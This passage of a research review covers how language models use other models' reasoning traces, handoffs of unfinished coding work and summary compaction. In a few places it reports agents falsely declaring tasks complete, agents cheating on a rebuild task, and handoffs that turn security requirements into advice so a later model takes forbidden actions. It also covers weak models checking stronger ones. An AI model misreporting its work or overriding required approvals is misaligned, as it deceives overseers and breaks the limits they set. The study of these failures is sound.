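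| Keep tool results from the last three turns | 43.8 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 4.2 |
| Give parts of the search to sub-agents | 54.0 | 57.4 | 6.4 | 30.4 |

All seven methods that Xia and colleagues tried raised this model's average accuracy across the three benchmarks, from 54.4% to between 59.3% and 64.9%. GLM-4.7's average accuracy rose from 51.8% to between 57.5% and 60.4%.

The methods worked largely by keeping the model searching. With summaries, Qwen3.5 almost stopped giving up, but it ran out of turns or context in 38% of attempts. When it summarised later, at 64,000 tokens, many more attempts ended inconclusively (20.2%) and far fewer were left unfinished (16.0%), yet accuracy was nearly the same at 45.0%. Preventing a model from giving up therefore helps only if the model has the time and ability to find the answer.

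### Why shortening helps one task and hurts another

The tasks differ enough to explain much of the disagreement between Mittal and Xia and colleagues. More steps can lower success in a sequence of edits, because each edit may ruin the result, but raise it in a search, because each step may find the answer. If every search had an independent 3% chance of success, for example, 22 searches would succeed 49% of the time and 47 searches 76% of the time.

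The records also differ in content. A failed search can usually be removed without much loss, but a missing edit makes the final string wrong. Agents can lose useful information in practice too. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed and only a fragment of the history survived. The agents repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

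This doesn't fully account for Mittal's result, because the compressed version carried the current state forward. Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent turns improved Gemma 3 12B's performance on the addition task, where the latest total also contains everything the model needs from the past. The results may differ because the full record let Mittal's models work out the answer again from the original operations, whereas a mistake in the carried-forward state was permanent.

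Serval's follow-up experiments show how much the accuracy of that state matters. When Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts to be 10 too high, the error persisted in all 20 runs. Repeating the correct count before every message fixed it within two steps. In tests with irrelevant text, none of the 20 runs with this reminder had counting errors, compared with 15 of 20 without it. The reminder made the input slightly longer, so it must have helped by supplying the correct count before each message.

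## Can one model make use of another model's reasoning?

A weaker model that reads a stronger model's complete reasoning trace usually gets close to the stronger model's accuracy, so a long trace does not simply overwhelm the model reading it. On maths problems, however, much of this success comes from finding the answer in the trace. Models can also build on reasoning that stops before the answer, but they do so less reliably, and a fragment from early in the trace can lower their accuracy. Weaker models seem to have more trouble with traces that skip steps than with long traces.

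### Complete traces

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models (the senders) write reasoning traces, then gave these to four weaker models (the receivers). All seven were open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The researchers divided each trace into ten parts of similar length and gave the receiver the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace.

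The researchers tested the receivers in two modes. In answer-at-once mode, they closed the reasoning after the supplied text, so the receiver had to answer without reasoning further. In continue-reasoning mode, they left the reasoning open, so the receiver could add its own before answering.

The problems came from the benchmarks AIME, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic. MMLU-Pro has exam questions with up to ten options, and ZebraLogic has puzzles whose clues determine a whole grid of facts, such as who lives in which house and which phone they own. The table gives averages across the models. The last two rows show how often the receiver's first correct answer came before the supplied text contained the complete answer, counting only problems that the sender solved and the receiver got right at least once.

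| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers alone, % correct | 34.4 | 57.3 | 26.2 |
| Senders alone, % correct | 77.0 | 80.0 | 88.6 |
| Gap to the sender with the complete trace, in points | 0.17 | 0.46 | 3.63 |
| First correct before the answer appeared, answering at once | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| First correct before the answer appeared, continuing to reason | 88.1% | – | 77.1% |

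With the complete trace, the receivers almost matched the senders. Part of the remaining gap on ZebraLogic came from answers in the wrong format. If long reasoning overwhelmed weak models, the receivers should have fallen well short of the senders, especially Qwen3-0.6B, which solved only 15.6% of the AIME problems on its own.

But a complete trace normally contains the final answer, and models handle long inputs best when they only have to find a single stated fact. A receiver that copied every final answer, right or wrong, would match the sender's accuracy. The small gaps in accuracy therefore show that the receivers could find the conclusion, but not that they followed the reasoning.

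### Reading off the answer or continuing the work

Results from the shorter portions suggest that the receivers were mostly copying the answer from the supplied text. When they had to answer at once on AIME, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only when that text contained the answer. With Qwen3-4B as the sender, all four receivers' accuracy also rose at nearly the same points in the trace, despite their different abilities.

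When the receivers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the answer appeared in the trace. This figure overstates how much the traces helped. The receivers could solve about a third of the problems alone, and each had several chances to get a problem right because the researchers retested it with each longer portion of the trace.

Stronger evidence comes from 494 cases in which a receiver failed without a trace but succeeded with a partial trace that did not yet contain the answer. Another model classified these partial traces by how they helped. Of these, 235 mainly set up an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases, and 234 already contained intermediate results. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, so these counts are approximate.

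ZebraLogic shows the same contrast between modes in more detail, because a trace can contain part of the answer. When the receivers had to answer at once, an average of 82.8% of the grid had appeared in the trace by the time they first got the puzzle right. When they could continue reasoning, the average was only 37.7%, so they must have worked out much of the rest themselves.

On MMLU-Pro, even in answer-at-once mode, the receivers often gave the right answer before it appeared in the trace. They could already answer some of the questions without the traces, and repeated guessing probably helped too, so it is hard to tell how much the traces contributed on this benchmark.

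Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement between receivers could show when a sender had reasoned enough. On AIME, they stopped the sender's trace once all four receivers had given the same answer for two consecutive portions of it. In continue-reasoning mode, this used 73.7% of the sender's reasoning and lowered accuracy by 0.74 points. Stopping the first time two receivers agreed used 41.3% but lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. The saving may disappear in practice, because the receivers' own reasoning also takes time and money.

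### Recovering from bad reasoning and building on good reasoning

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) inserted outside text into a model's reasoning trace. They tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two abilities, which they call recoverability and guidability.

To test recoverability, they interrupted a model's reasoning trace on a problem it could solve, at one of five points from the start to 80% of the way through. They inserted the first fifth of the model's trace for a different problem, then let the model continue. On problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time in maths and 59.1% in code.

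To test guidability, the researchers took problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. They started its reasoning with 20% to 80% of a trace from a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) and let it finish. They left out the five strongest models in maths because those models failed too few problems. The table shows maths results for seven of the 15 models, as percentages.

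| Model | Accuracy alone | Recovered from misleading text | Solved with guidance, problems all tested models fail | Solved with guidance, problems this model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 81.4 | 8.7 | 35.0 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 5.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 6.1 | 29.9 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 9.2 | 22.5 |
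| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | – | – |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | – | – |

A high maths score doesn't guarantee that a model can recover. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest score of all 15 models but recovered only a third of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B almost always did.

Training seems to explain more of the difference than any fixed limit on what a model can process. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct traces from three teacher models. The models that learned from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, although their maths scores were similar. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers in its own attempts, closed this gap without making the models larger.

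The misleading text did the most harm at the start of the trace, where a model usually restates the question. When the researchers kept the model's original first paragraph, average recoverability rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. Restating the question added no information, since it was already in the prompt. It probably helped by putting needed information close to where the model was working, as the repeated count did in Serval's record-processing task.

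The errors a receiver gets would normally be in a flawed attempt at the same problem, rather than text about an unrelated one. The wrong drafts in *Contextual Drag* are closer to that normal case.

The guidability results are worse than they appear, because 18.6% of the supplied maths passages already contained the correct answer. Models often rejected that answer and followed incorrect reasoning instead, as some also do when researchers insert a full solution into a model's own reasoning trace. Scores for code were higher, at up to 47.3% on the problems that all the tested models failed, but most of the guiding text for code already contained the answer.

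### Why the results on partial traces differ

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, got much better results from partial traces than Li and Goyal did. They define the potential of a partial trace c for a problem x as

pot(c; x) = P(correct answer | x, c)

This is the probability that a model continuing from c will solve the problem. They estimate it by letting the model continue many times, usually 128, and counting the correct answers. Qwen3-0.6B became considerably more accurate on AIME problems when given as little as 20% of a trace from a stronger model. Traces from Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family, helped most, but the quite different traces from GPT-OSS-20B also helped.

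The choice of problems probably explains much of the disagreement. Li and Goyal's lowest scores come from problems that ten models all failed to solve, including two with 32 billion parameters. Scores were two to nine times as high on the problems that each model failed individually. Bachmann and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues used ordinary AIME sets, which also contain problems only slightly beyond the receiver's ability, and partial reasoning may help mainly with those. An experiment could test this by grouping the problems by how often the receiver solves them alone and supplying the same traces for every group.

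Which steps are hard also depends on the model receiving the reasoning. In one AIME problem, a woman walks 9 kilometres at different speeds and stops at a coffee shop. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to set up two equations, solve them for her speed, and use the speed to find the time in the shop. Solving for the speed barely raised the model's potential, because it could usually do that part already. The potential rose much more once the model had finished the apparently easy part, finding the time in the shop and adding it to the walking time. If another model passed on its reasoning but omitted those last steps as obvious, it would leave out the steps that help Qwen2.5-1.5B most.

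Traces can also contain detours. Bachmann and colleagues found sharp drops in potential in 18% of the correct traces written by Qwen3-32B and in 41% of those written by Qwen3-0.6B. The sender recovered in these cases, but a receiver given only the first part of such a trace may get the detour without the correction.

### Changing models in mid-solution

A model can do worse with an early fragment of another model's reasoning than with no help. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had smaller models finish solutions that larger ones had started, using the 5,000 test problems of the MATH benchmark. They chose where to cut each solution from the probabilities that the larger model had assigned to its own tokens, so passages where it was less certain counted for more than other passages of the same length. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all problems,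 including those that the larger model got wrong.

| Sender (accuracy alone) | Receiver | Receiver alone | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1) | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1) | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8) | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8) | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

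When Llama-3.1-8B continued from a quarter of either sender's solution, it scored 4 to 6 points lower than when it worked alone. With 5,000 problems, a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The fragment may have committed the model to an approach that it could not complete. The prompt for continuing a solution also differed from the prompt for solving a problem from scratch, which could account for some of the drop. Having the model continue a fragment of its own solution with the continuation prompt would show how much of the drop is due to the prompt.

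Lu and colleagues' figures give only weak support to their conclusion that models continue reasoning better when it comes from their own family. When given the first 75% of a solution, Llama-3.1-8B gained 16 points in accuracy from Gemma-3-4B's reasoning but only 2 from Llama-3.1-70B's. Gemma-3-1B gained 19 points from Gemma-3-4B's reasoning and 6 from Llama-3.1-70B's. Both models did better with reasoning from Gemma-3-4B, which was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B, and the way it wrote its solutions may also have helped.

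### When the supplied reasoning is wrong

A model that readily follows another model's reasoning may also follow its mistakes. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, paired four sender models with seven receivers of 2 to 70 billion parameters and measured the reliability, usefulness and safety of the transfer. Reliability is how often the receiver reached the sender's conclusion, right or wrong. Usefulness is the share of the receiver's own errors that a correct reasoning trace fixed. To test safety, they had each sender rewrite its trace in the same style but with a fatal error, and measured the share of the receiver's correct answers that became wrong. The table shows averages over all 28 pairs, in percent.

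| Benchmark | Reached the sender's conclusion | Errors repaired | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 96.6 | 73.2 | 49.2 |
| SVAMP, maths in words | 96.0 | 73.4 | 40.4 |
| ARC, science | 81.9 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 80.5 | 74.0 | 29.9 |

The first two measures are hard to reconcile. Falcon3-10B reached the senders' conclusion on 97% of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. But of the 688 problems that all the senders solved and Falcon3-10B failed without the traces, it solved only 49% when given them. The roughly 350 remaining errors would limit its agreement with the senders to about 73%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the two tests differed, perhaps because the traces in the agreement test still contained the final answer.

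Some of the errors may also have been answers in the wrong format. On its own, Gemma3-12B got only 50 of 757 science questions right (7%), although guessing among four options should give about 25%. A trace that showed the expected format could have fixed such errors without improving the model's reasoning.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a transfer depends mostly on the receiver and the harm mostly on the sender. The number of repaired errors varied much more between receivers than between senders, which supports the conclusion about benefit. The conclusion about harm is weaker, because the difference between senders partly reflects how often they followed the instruction to corrupt their traces. On GSM8K, these traces overturned 77% of correct answers when they came from Phi-4-Reasoning and only 15% when they came from DeepSeek-R1-14B, but DeepSeek often declined to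 corrupt its trace and returned a correct one.

The prompt also told the receivers to use the logic provided, which made it harder for them to reject a bad trace. None of the receivers had special training for long reasoning, whereas a small reasoning model in the false-claim experiment by Zhou and colleagues nearly always recovered if it could continue reasoning. Larger receivers did not always resist corrupted traces better. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-70B lost 36% of its correct answers to corrupted traces, while Phi-4, a fifth of its size, lost 27%.

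### Can a weaker model check a stronger one?

Developers may want a weaker model to check a stronger model's reasoning because the weaker one is cheaper to run or because they trust it more. The weaker model can do this only if it can follow the stronger model's reasoning trace. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (March 2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito call this property of a trace legibility and measure it by what weak models can do with parts of the trace.

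They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition maths, GPQA's science questions and logic questions from a law school admission test. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, read increasingly large parts of each trace and could then write up to 1,024 tokens before answering. The main score, called first-order transfer utility, is

transfer utility = average of μ(x) over all the portions x

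where μ(x) is the share of problems that the weak models get right after reading the first x% of the trace. The researchers used only problems that all 12 strong models had solved, so the differences come from how the models wrote their reasoning and not from whether they found the answer.

A trace could score highly just by giving the answer in its first line. A second score detects this by measuring how evenly the weak models' first successes are spread along the trace. The researchers also recalculated the main score using only portions that did not yet contain the answer, and the ranking of the models stayed similar (average correlation of 0.84).

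The next table shows seven of the 12 models. Rank 1 in the third column means the most useful traces, and rank 1 in the last column means the shortest.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral Small | 62 | 12 | 2 |
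| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49 | 7 | 1 |

Trace length predicts transfer utility better than model accuracy does, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.39 respectively. Roytburg and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranks second to last, but Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were also among the most accurate, rank first and third. The weak models did better with the longer traces, which is the opposite of what simple overload would predict.

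Transfer utility also helps to predict how well a weak model can check the reasoning. The researchers had weak models judge whether traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces contained errors inserted by another model, and others contained natural errors on problems that most of the strong models failed. In maths, the checkers' precision (the share of traces flagged as wrong that really were wrong) was higher for traces from models with higher transfer utility. With Phi-3-Mini as the checker, the correlation was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones.

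Checkers can score much lower on natural errors than on inserted ones. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of errors found. For DeepSeek-R1's maths traces, the checkers' F1 was 0.90 on inserted errors and 0.85 on natural ones. For GPT-OSS-120B's traces, the scores were 0.83 and 0.47. A developer who tested only with inserted errors would have overestimated how well a weak model could check GPT-OSS-120B.

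For the logic questions, higher transfer utility correlated with higher precision on inserted errors, but not with finding more of them. For the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for trace length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can check a line of algebra but can't verify a scientific fact it doesn't know, however clearly the trace states it. These results are correlations across 12 models, so they don't show that training a model to write more explicit traces would make its reasoning easier to check.

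### Long traces and terse traces

A trace's length is its number of tokens, and its density is how much reasoning each token conveys. Removing repetition shortens a trace while keeping every step. Omitting steps also shortens it, but the reader then has to work them out.

*CoT-X* (2025) tested how much of a reasoning trace another model needs, using 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Eight models served as both senders and receivers, giving 64 pairings. A summariser reduced each trace to between 64 and 1,024 tokens, and the researchers compared the summary with the same number of tokens from the start of the original trace. At 64 tokens, average accuracy was 52% with the summary and 37% with the opening. The gains flattened at around 512 tokens, which suggests that the rest of the trace was mostly redundant.

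The shortest summaries probably had an advantage because the summariser was designed to keep the conclusion and the key evidence at that length, whereas the opening of a trace rarely contains the conclusion. The receivers may again have been finding the answer in the summary. The smallest receivers gained most from summaries and were the most sensitive to the quality and format of a trace.

The density of a reasoning trace seems to matter more when the model reading it is weak than when it is strong. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) found that strong readers could make almost full use of GPT-6 Astra's terse traces, while weaker readers got less from them. The comparison did not isolate terseness as the cause.

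Compression can also shift work from the writer to the model that reads the text. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) reports that stronger compression of supplied text often made the answering model write more reasoning, which offset part of the saving in input tokens. If the compressed text leaves out details, the answering model has to reconstruct them or account for the uncertainty.

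Under cognitive load theory, the same trace should be harder for a reader who knows less. A weak model has to derive or guess a missing step that a strong model can supply from what it has learned. The evidence on terse traces fits this prediction. The theory also holds that too much material overloads a reader, but there is little support for that here, at least at these lengths. The longest traces in the study by Roytburg and colleagues averaged about 5,700 tokens per model, far fewer than the 30,000 or more at which some models lost the most accuracy in earlier tests.

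An experiment could separate the effects of length and density by giving weak receivers three versions of one terse trace: the original, one with every missing step written out, and one that repeats parts of the original until it is as long as the second. If missing steps are the obstacle, only the second version should help. Receivers should do worse with the third version than with the original if length is the obstacle.

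## What should be handed over with unfinished work: the full record, a summary or nothing?

What to hand over depends mainly on which model did the earlier work. In coding tasks, a weaker model does better with a stronger model's record. A stronger model continuing a weaker model's work does better without the record, and better still if it starts over. A summary takes less compute to read than a full record and usually lets the work continue, but it often leaves out instructions about what the next model must not do. Writing each summary from the previous one loses still more, but letting the writer consult the original record prevents most of that extra loss.

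A handoff happens when unfinished work passes to another model or to a fresh session of the same one. With a reasoning trace for a single problem, the receiver inherits only text. With an agent's work, it inherits the agent's record and also the changes the agent made to files or other things outside the text.

### Switching models partway through a coding task

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent edits the code, and tests check whether it solved the problem. The researchers paired a cheap model with a more capable one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. One model started each task and the other took over, and the researchers tested both orders. They used seven switch points. The earliest was the step by which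 5% of the starting model's runs on similarly difficult tasks had ended, and the latest was the step by which half had ended.

The receiver always got the original task and the edited files. It also got one of four things: the full record of reasoning, commands and results; a summary by the outgoing model; a summary the receiver wrote after reading the record; or only a note that a previous agent had worked on the task.

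To compare these, Ganz and colleagues calculated how much of the quality gap between the two models each handoff recovered:

quality recovery = 100 × (R − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak)

R is the percentage of tasks solved after the handoff, and the other two terms are the percentages that the weaker and stronger models solve alone. For example, when Sol took over from Luna without the record, recovery was 100 × (79.7 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7), or 84%. The table shows the results when the stronger model took over, averaged over the seven switch points.

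| What the stronger model received | Claude, solved (%) | Claude, cost per task | Claude, gap recovered (%) | GPT, solved (%) | GPT, cost per task | GPT, gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | $0.40 | 0 | 58.7 | $0.06 | 0 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | $0.72 | 100 | 83.7 | $0.47 | 100 |
| Full record | 69.2 | $1.61 | 47 | 67.5 | $0.36 | 36 |
| Summary by the weaker model | 71.8 | $0.75 | 60 | 68.8 | $0.27 | 40 |
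| Summary by the stronger model | 69.6 | $0.98 | 49 | 68.8 | $0.43 | 40 |
| No record | 72.4 | $0.81 | 64 | 79.7 | $0.50 | 84 |

The stronger model in each pair recovered less than half of the gap when given the full record. Dropping the record raised the share of solved tasks by 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and by 12.2 for GPT (9.2 to 15.4).

Having the stronger model start again was better than any of these handoffs. Ganz and colleagues added the cost of the weaker model's abandoned work to the cost of a fresh run by the stronger one. For Claude, the total was $0.90 per task, far less than continuing from the full record, and Opus solved 79.2% of the tasks. For GPT, the total was $0.51, one cent more than continuing without the record, and Sol solved 4 percentage points more of the tasks. The weaker models' unfinished edits were therefore of very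 little use to the stronger ones. The hardest tasks may be an exception. On these, Opus with a summary or no record cost less than Opus alone and recovered 65% to 74% of the gap, but there were only about 24 such tasks at each switch point.

The results reversed when the weaker model took over. The baselines in the next table differ from those above because different tasks were still unfinished at the switch.

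| What the weaker model received | Claude, solved (%) | Claude, cost per task | Claude, gap recovered (%) | GPT, solved (%) | GPT, cost per task | GPT, gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 54.6 | $0.41 | 0 | 63.6 | $0.05 | 0 |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8 | $0.85 | 100 | 85.8 | $0.47 | 100 |
| Full record | 65.6 | $0.51 | 50 | 81.0 | $0.41 | 79 |
| Summary by the stronger model | 66.8 | $0.52 | 56 | 79.8 | $0.43 | 72 |
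| Summary by the weaker model | 63.7 | $0.53 | 42 | 80.4 | $0.42 | 75 |
| No record | 60.9 | $0.59 | 28 | 75.4 | $0.43 | 53 |

Here, dropping the record lowered the share of solved tasks by about 5 points in both pairs and didn't save money. Without the record, Haiku needed 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as with a summary from Opus, probably because it had to rediscover what Opus had already found.

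### When the receiver is no stronger

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) report results that seem at first to contradict those for stronger receivers. They interrupted Qwen3.6-27B on 75 tasks from the same benchmark, at up to three points per task: after its first edit, after its first test result and after its first edit following a failed test. Three open models then continued from each of the 181 resulting states. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and, in brackets, the median number of actions and tool results the receiver needed.

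| Receiver | Files only | Full record | Summary | Notes with fixed headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4 (99) | 52.5 (41) | 51.4 (53) | 50.8 (55) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5 (49) | 49.2 (21) | 44.2 (33) | 43.6 (39) |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3 (175) | 49.2 (73) | 43.6 (123) | 44.8 (125) |

The full record helped all three models and more than halved their work. It made the first prompt about twelve times as long, with a median of 87,000 characters, but the models still read half as much or less in total because they had less to rediscover. The gains from summaries and notes were statistically significant only for Devstral.

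Both studies are consistent with the rule that a record helps when the model that wrote it was at least as capable as the model reading it. None of the receivers in *Handoff Debt* was much stronger than Qwen3.6-27B, and Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks from the files alone, gained the most. The prompts may also have contributed to the difference between the studies, since KC and Budathoki told receivers to treat the record as evidence to verify, while Ganz and colleagues passed on the full record without mentioning the change of model. When Ganz and colleagues mentioned the change to Opus, the share of solved tasks rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so a warning alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

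The effect of handing over the full record also depends on the kind of task. Ganz and colleagues tested 535 tasks in which the user reveals the requirements over several messages. With the full record, Opus recovered 86% of the gap when it took over from Haiku, while Haiku recovered only 31% when it took over from Opus. The second model is the first to see the complete request, so it helps if the second model is the stronger one. On 200 difficult web-search questions, Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap after inheriting Luna's searches. Even a fruitless search is useful to the next model because it rules something out, whereas a mistaken edit or diagnosis can mislead it.

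### Wrong turns or sheer volume?

A weaker model's record could do harm through anchoring, where the receiver sticks to an approach or conclusion already in the record, or through overload caused by its length. Ganz and colleagues' design can't fully separate these causes, because dropping or summarising a record changes both its content and its length. But several details of the results favour anchoring, at least for the GPT pair.

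Compared with receiving no record, receiving the full record lowered Sol's score by about four times as many percentage points as Opus's, even though Sol inherited far less text. Opus inherited about 47 steps on average and Sol about 10, calculated by subtracting the steps of a fresh run from the total after a restart. In the web-search test, Sol inherited about 23 steps and recovered nearly the whole gap.

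Shortening the record also did little for Sol, which solved 68.8% of tasks with either summary, 67.5% with the full record and 79.7% with neither. If the record's length had caused the harm, a summary should have removed most of it. Luna's interpretation of the problem seems to have held Sol back even when summarized. For Opus, Haiku's summary worked almost as well as no record, which fits either explanation.

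One possible explanation is that Sol treated the job as nearly finished after reading Luna's full record. It took only about 7 more steps, compared with 15 when it had just the files and 17 when it worked from scratch. Opus took about 27 steps with or without Haiku's record, so stopping early can't explain its losses.

A direct test would replace the weaker model's record with neutral text of the same length. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran a similar comparison with small Qwen2.5-Coder models. When a model's program failed, the model could retry up to eight times, either from the original prompt alone or with the failed program included. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the tasks from the original prompt alone and 68.8% when the prompt included its failures. The 3-billion model scored 77.8% and 70.9%, while the 7-billion model showed no significant difference.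 When the prompt included a failed program, between a third and two thirds of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt. Adding two correct programs for other tasks, a comparable amount of code, had no measurable effect.

Verma's result is good evidence for anchoring in small models that reread their own short programs. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar pattern in small agents that use tools. After the agents saw a call fail, their most likely next action was often to repeat it. But neither result rules out overload in a strong model that reads a long record it didn't write.

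### Wrong turns in the files

Edited files can mislead the next model even when the record is deleted. Opus solved 72.4% of the tasks when given only the files Haiku had edited, and 79.2% from a clean start.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, studied this effect separately. They collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete although its work failed hidden tests. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, received the original request and the files or machine as the first agent had left them, but no record and no sign that anything was wrong. Their success rates were lower than with a clean start on the same tasks, by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 20.6 to 34.9 on the other.

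In most of the failed runs on the first benchmark (58.9% to 88.2%, depending on the model), exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The same models passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. The inherited work usually looked almost finished, with a median of 98.4% of the tests already passing. The models tended to use it as a guide to what remained instead of checking it against the request. They had no record to read, so the length of a record can't have caused these failures.

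### What summaries leave out

Compaction means replacing a long record with a written summary from which the work continues. It lets an agent work beyond the limit of its context window, and in long web searches it can keep a model from ending the search too early.

Compaction, which replaces the earlier record with a summary, doesn't necessarily lower scores in long coding tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, started compaction at lengths from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose windows hold about a million tokens, scored about the same at every starting length. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on reproducing research papers when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. That test covered only three papers, with two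 runs each.

The same summaries also lost rules that the scores did not measure. In a task that required rebuilding a program from scratch, the prompt forbade copying the original, using the internet and building on the original program. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summariser had been explicitly told to keep such constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and Opus's 0.51. The models compacted at different rates, so part of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may reflect which models reached a tenth. Salle and colleagues also found that cheating began before the first compaction, so these runs don't show that a lost rule led an agent to cheat.

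In 44 real coding sessions, users gave 269 instructions before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a program's purpose by rereading its files, but an instruction such as "don't change the database" may exist only in the conversation.

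*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules among the first details that compression discards. *You don't need long context* (2026) says that summaries also tend to overemphasise whatever the record repeats, even if it no longer matters to the work.

The safest way to protect the original instructions is to keep them in the context word for word and summarise only the work. Ganz and colleagues did this with the task description in all their handoffs, so summarising could not remove it. Instructions that a user adds later should also be kept word for word, which requires the software to recognise them as instructions.

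### Requirements that become advice

A summary can mention a rule without conveying that it must be followed. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to send a document to a vendor before a deadline, although the required security approval is missing. A reviewer notices the problem, but the handoff then describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The next model acknowledges that the approval is missing and still asks for the document to be sent.

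Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such cases with six model configurations. In every case, a reviewer with full information had correctly identified the obstacle. Another model call wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the underlying policy. The table shows how often the handoff weakened or lost the requirement and how often the last model chose a forbidden action.

| Form of the handoff | Requirement weakened or lost (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
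|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on directly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Similar past case offered as a precedent | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Existing plan placed before the requirement | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Repeated statements that the risk is low | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Missing approval left for the next agent to settle | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Summary through several stages | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Staged summary that keeps set fields | 27.8 | 0.0 |

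These figures don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail, because several of the conditions steered the writer towards weakening the requirement, and the last model had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and to proceed despite mere caveats. A separate test with less pressure gives a better idea of how plain summaries perform. One light summary weakened the requirement in 25.0% of cases and led to no forbidden actions, while a two-stage summary weakened it in all 48 cases and led to forbidden actions in 54.2%. Models also differed greatly. Across all conditions in the main experiment, the rate of weakened requirements was 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B and 70.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning.

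Sun and colleagues repaired 64 faulty handoffs by adding four facts: that the action must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it and what the agent may do in the meantime. The share of runs in which the next model recognised the obstacle rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, stating that the action must stop was enough to eliminate forbidden actions, but naming the unmet condition without that statement left them at 73.4%.

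Telling the last model to check for authorisation also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%. But this didn't change the handoff, so another model that read it without the same prompt could still take a forbidden action. A safe final action is therefore weak evidence that a handoff preserved the rules.

### Permissions and rules that nobody gave

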